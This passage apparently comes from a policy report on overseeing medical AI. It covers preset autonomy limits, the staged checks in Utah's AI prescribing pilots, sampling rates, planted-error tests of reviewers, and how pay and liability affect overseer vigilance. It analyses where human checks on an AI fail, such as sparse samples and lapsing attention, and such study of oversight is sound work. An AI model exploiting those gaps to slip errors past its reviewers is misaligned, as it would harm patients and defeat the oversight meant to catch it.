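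Separating the people who check the AI's work from those who set limits on its use slows decisions and leaves them to people who know less about how the AI fails. A committee that has never checked a draft may rely heavily on training certificates, so it also needs to see how many planted errors the checkers caught. A doctor with a small practice can't separate the roles and would need an insurer or regulator to set the limits.

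### Limits set before the training

An organisation can write down how much the AI may do, and what results would justify allowing it more, before any overseer takes a training course. Finishing the course then doesn't by itself expand what the AI may do. The ceiling on autonomy in the economic model described earlier works in the same way.

Many places limit new drivers in this way. Learners must first drive with an adult, then may drive without one, though perhaps not at night or with teenage passengers, before getting a full licence. A Cochrane review by Russell and colleagues (2011) found that such schemes reduced crashes among young drivers. They work partly by keeping teenagers off the road at dangerous times, as a limit on an AI would keep it away from dangerous tasks. But an AI's limits could be lifted based on its results rather than after a set time, as is usual for drivers.

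Who writes the limits also matters. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote standing rules for their own AI agent blocked less overreach than those who judged each action. Some of the rules let the agent act without asking, so they worked as permissions as well as limits. Overseers should be able to lower a preset limit but not raise it.

### Counts and performance in Utah

The table compares the three prescribing pilots in Utah. Nolla's, which began in October 2026, is the only one that issues first prescriptions.

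| Pilot | Doctor checks every case first | Doctor checks afterwards | Final stage | Score the AI must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legion, psychiatric renewals | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Monthly samples | Over 98% agreement, then 99% |
| Doctronic, general renewals | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5 to 10% each month | Benchmarks without figures |
| Nolla, acne treatments | First 100 patients | 500 patients | Weekly samples | No figure reported |

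Nolla's stages reportedly depend on patient counts. ASCO AI in Oncology gives the number of patients in the first two stages and mentions no score that the AI has to reach. Performance may still matter, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) binds Nolla to the safety measures and testing in its proposal. All parties must sign any change to the proposal, so the company can't loosen the checks by itself. The agreement runs for 12 months.

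The Doctronic pilot combines a patient count with a performance test. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum. In its reply to the medical board, the state added that the AI must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the second phase. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in the first phase. The state may have been waiting for better results, or the AI may not yet have seen 250 patients.

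If no threshold is set in advance, people can choose the measure after seeing the results. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals Doctronic's AI recommended. When they wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of cases. The second number can't be lower than the first, because only disagreements were reviewed again. If the state had set the threshold at 95 per cent, the AI would have failed on the first measure and passed on the second, and it would have failed Legion's 98 per cent threshold on both.

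Nolla cites an agreement rate of more than 96 per cent in real cases. That rate wouldn't clearly meet Legion's standard either, though a poorly chosen acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong psychiatric drug.

The counts are also small for the conclusions they have to support. If the first 100 patients come through without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. Legion's test is numerical, but an AI with a true agreement rate of 97 per cent would still pass the first stage by luck about one time in eight. Doctronic's list contains about 190 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would give an average of fewer than two cases per drug. IT Brief UK describes a tougher test, in which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The draft agreement lists nine classes, which would mean 2,250 prescriptions.

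Reviewing a sample catches rare errors slowly. Suppose the AI renews 2,000 prescriptions a month, one in 1,000 contains a serious error, and doctors review 5 per cent. On average, the first error would appear in the sample after ten months, when about 20 patients would have been affected, and the reviewing doctor would still have to notice it.

A preset limit can also become unreliable if the AI changes. Doctronic's physicians thought its AI was overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases it passed to them, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may help patients, but the cases already counted would have come from a more cautious version. A stricter rule would restart the count after any such change.

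Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic's second phase involves checking 10 per cent of cases, but the draft agreement requires doctors to review every one. The plan may have changed, or the article may be wrong.

Doctronic's draft says its physicians will be "specifically trained in the program", but Utah doesn't let the company shorten any of these stages by training them better. Utah doesn't appear to test the reviewers either, since the draft's benchmarks don't include planted errors. The stages take up doctors' time and, if the AI is as good as its makers believe, delay cheaper and quicker care for patients.

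### Pay and liability

Overseers have less reason to check carefully as the AI gets better. According to Knowledge at Wharton's summary of work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, even when a human and an AI would perform best together. Bastani and Cachon call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a radiologist values the effort of carefully checking a report at €1, and careful checking catches 80 per cent of errors. The hospital can't see the effort, so it pays a bonus for every report that turns out to be correct, and it can't fine anyone for a wrong one. The bonus has to be large enough that the increased chance of earning it is worth €1.

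| AI's error rate | Report correct without checking | Report correct with checking | Bonus needed per correct report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 99% | €25 |
| 1% | 99% | 99.8% | €125 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.98% | €1,250 |

Most of that money rewards the radiologist for the AI's accuracy. Real employers can also rely on conscience and the threat of dismissal, so they don't pay such sums. But the example explains why an employer might let checking lapse. Bastani and Cachon expect that some organisations will delay using advanced AI, some will rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, and some will prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

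Training somewhat lowers the bonus needed to keep an overseer vigilant. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a radiologist who catches 60 per cent of errors would need a bonus of €33, compared with €25 for one who catches 80 per cent. An employer that pays for results therefore has a reason to train its overseers even if it does not plan to expand the AI's role.

Planting errors can avoid most of the problem. Suppose the hospital plants two errors in every 100 reports and pays only for those the radiologist catches. A radiologist who checks carefully catches 1.6 of them on average, so a bonus of €62.50 per catch covers the €100 of effort. The hospital pays an average of €1 per report however rare the real errors are, because a radiologist who doesn't read the reports earns nothing. It would have to deduct something for false alarms, or radiologists could collect the bonuses by flagging everything.

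Knowledge at Wharton suggests another remedy, an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people could concentrate on the weak ones. For the hospital, a tool that always does poorly on one rare kind of bleed would be easier to oversee than one that makes the same number of errors at random. But if the errors are rare enough and do little harm, it may not be worth paying anyone to look for them.

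Research on incentives gives only general support. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) cites evidence that financial incentives improve performance in ordinary work, but says their role in work with AI is largely unexplored.

Liability can encourage vigilance without a bonus if it falls on someone who can do something about the errors. Nolla's agreement with Utah forbids the company to disclaim or limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs. IT Brief UK reports that Doctronic has taken out malpractice insurance that explicitly covers its AI. Insurance pays harmed patients, but it weakens the company's reason to prevent harm unless the insurer charges more after a bad record.

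Under the draft agreement with Doctronic, the state agrees not to take some disciplinary action against doctors who are only named as the prescriber and don't deal with the patient. That is fair to doctors who had no part in the decision, but it would be a poor rule for doctors whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, since they would risk less by approving everything.

Harsh liability can make overseers too cautious. If a radiologist could lose their job over one missed bleed but faces no penalty for rejecting a good AI draft, they will reject every draft that leaves them in doubt, and patients will wait longer for their results. Moving the liability to the developer doesn't fully solve the problem either, because in the model by De Chiara and colleagues, a developer may respond to better checking by building a less accurate AI.
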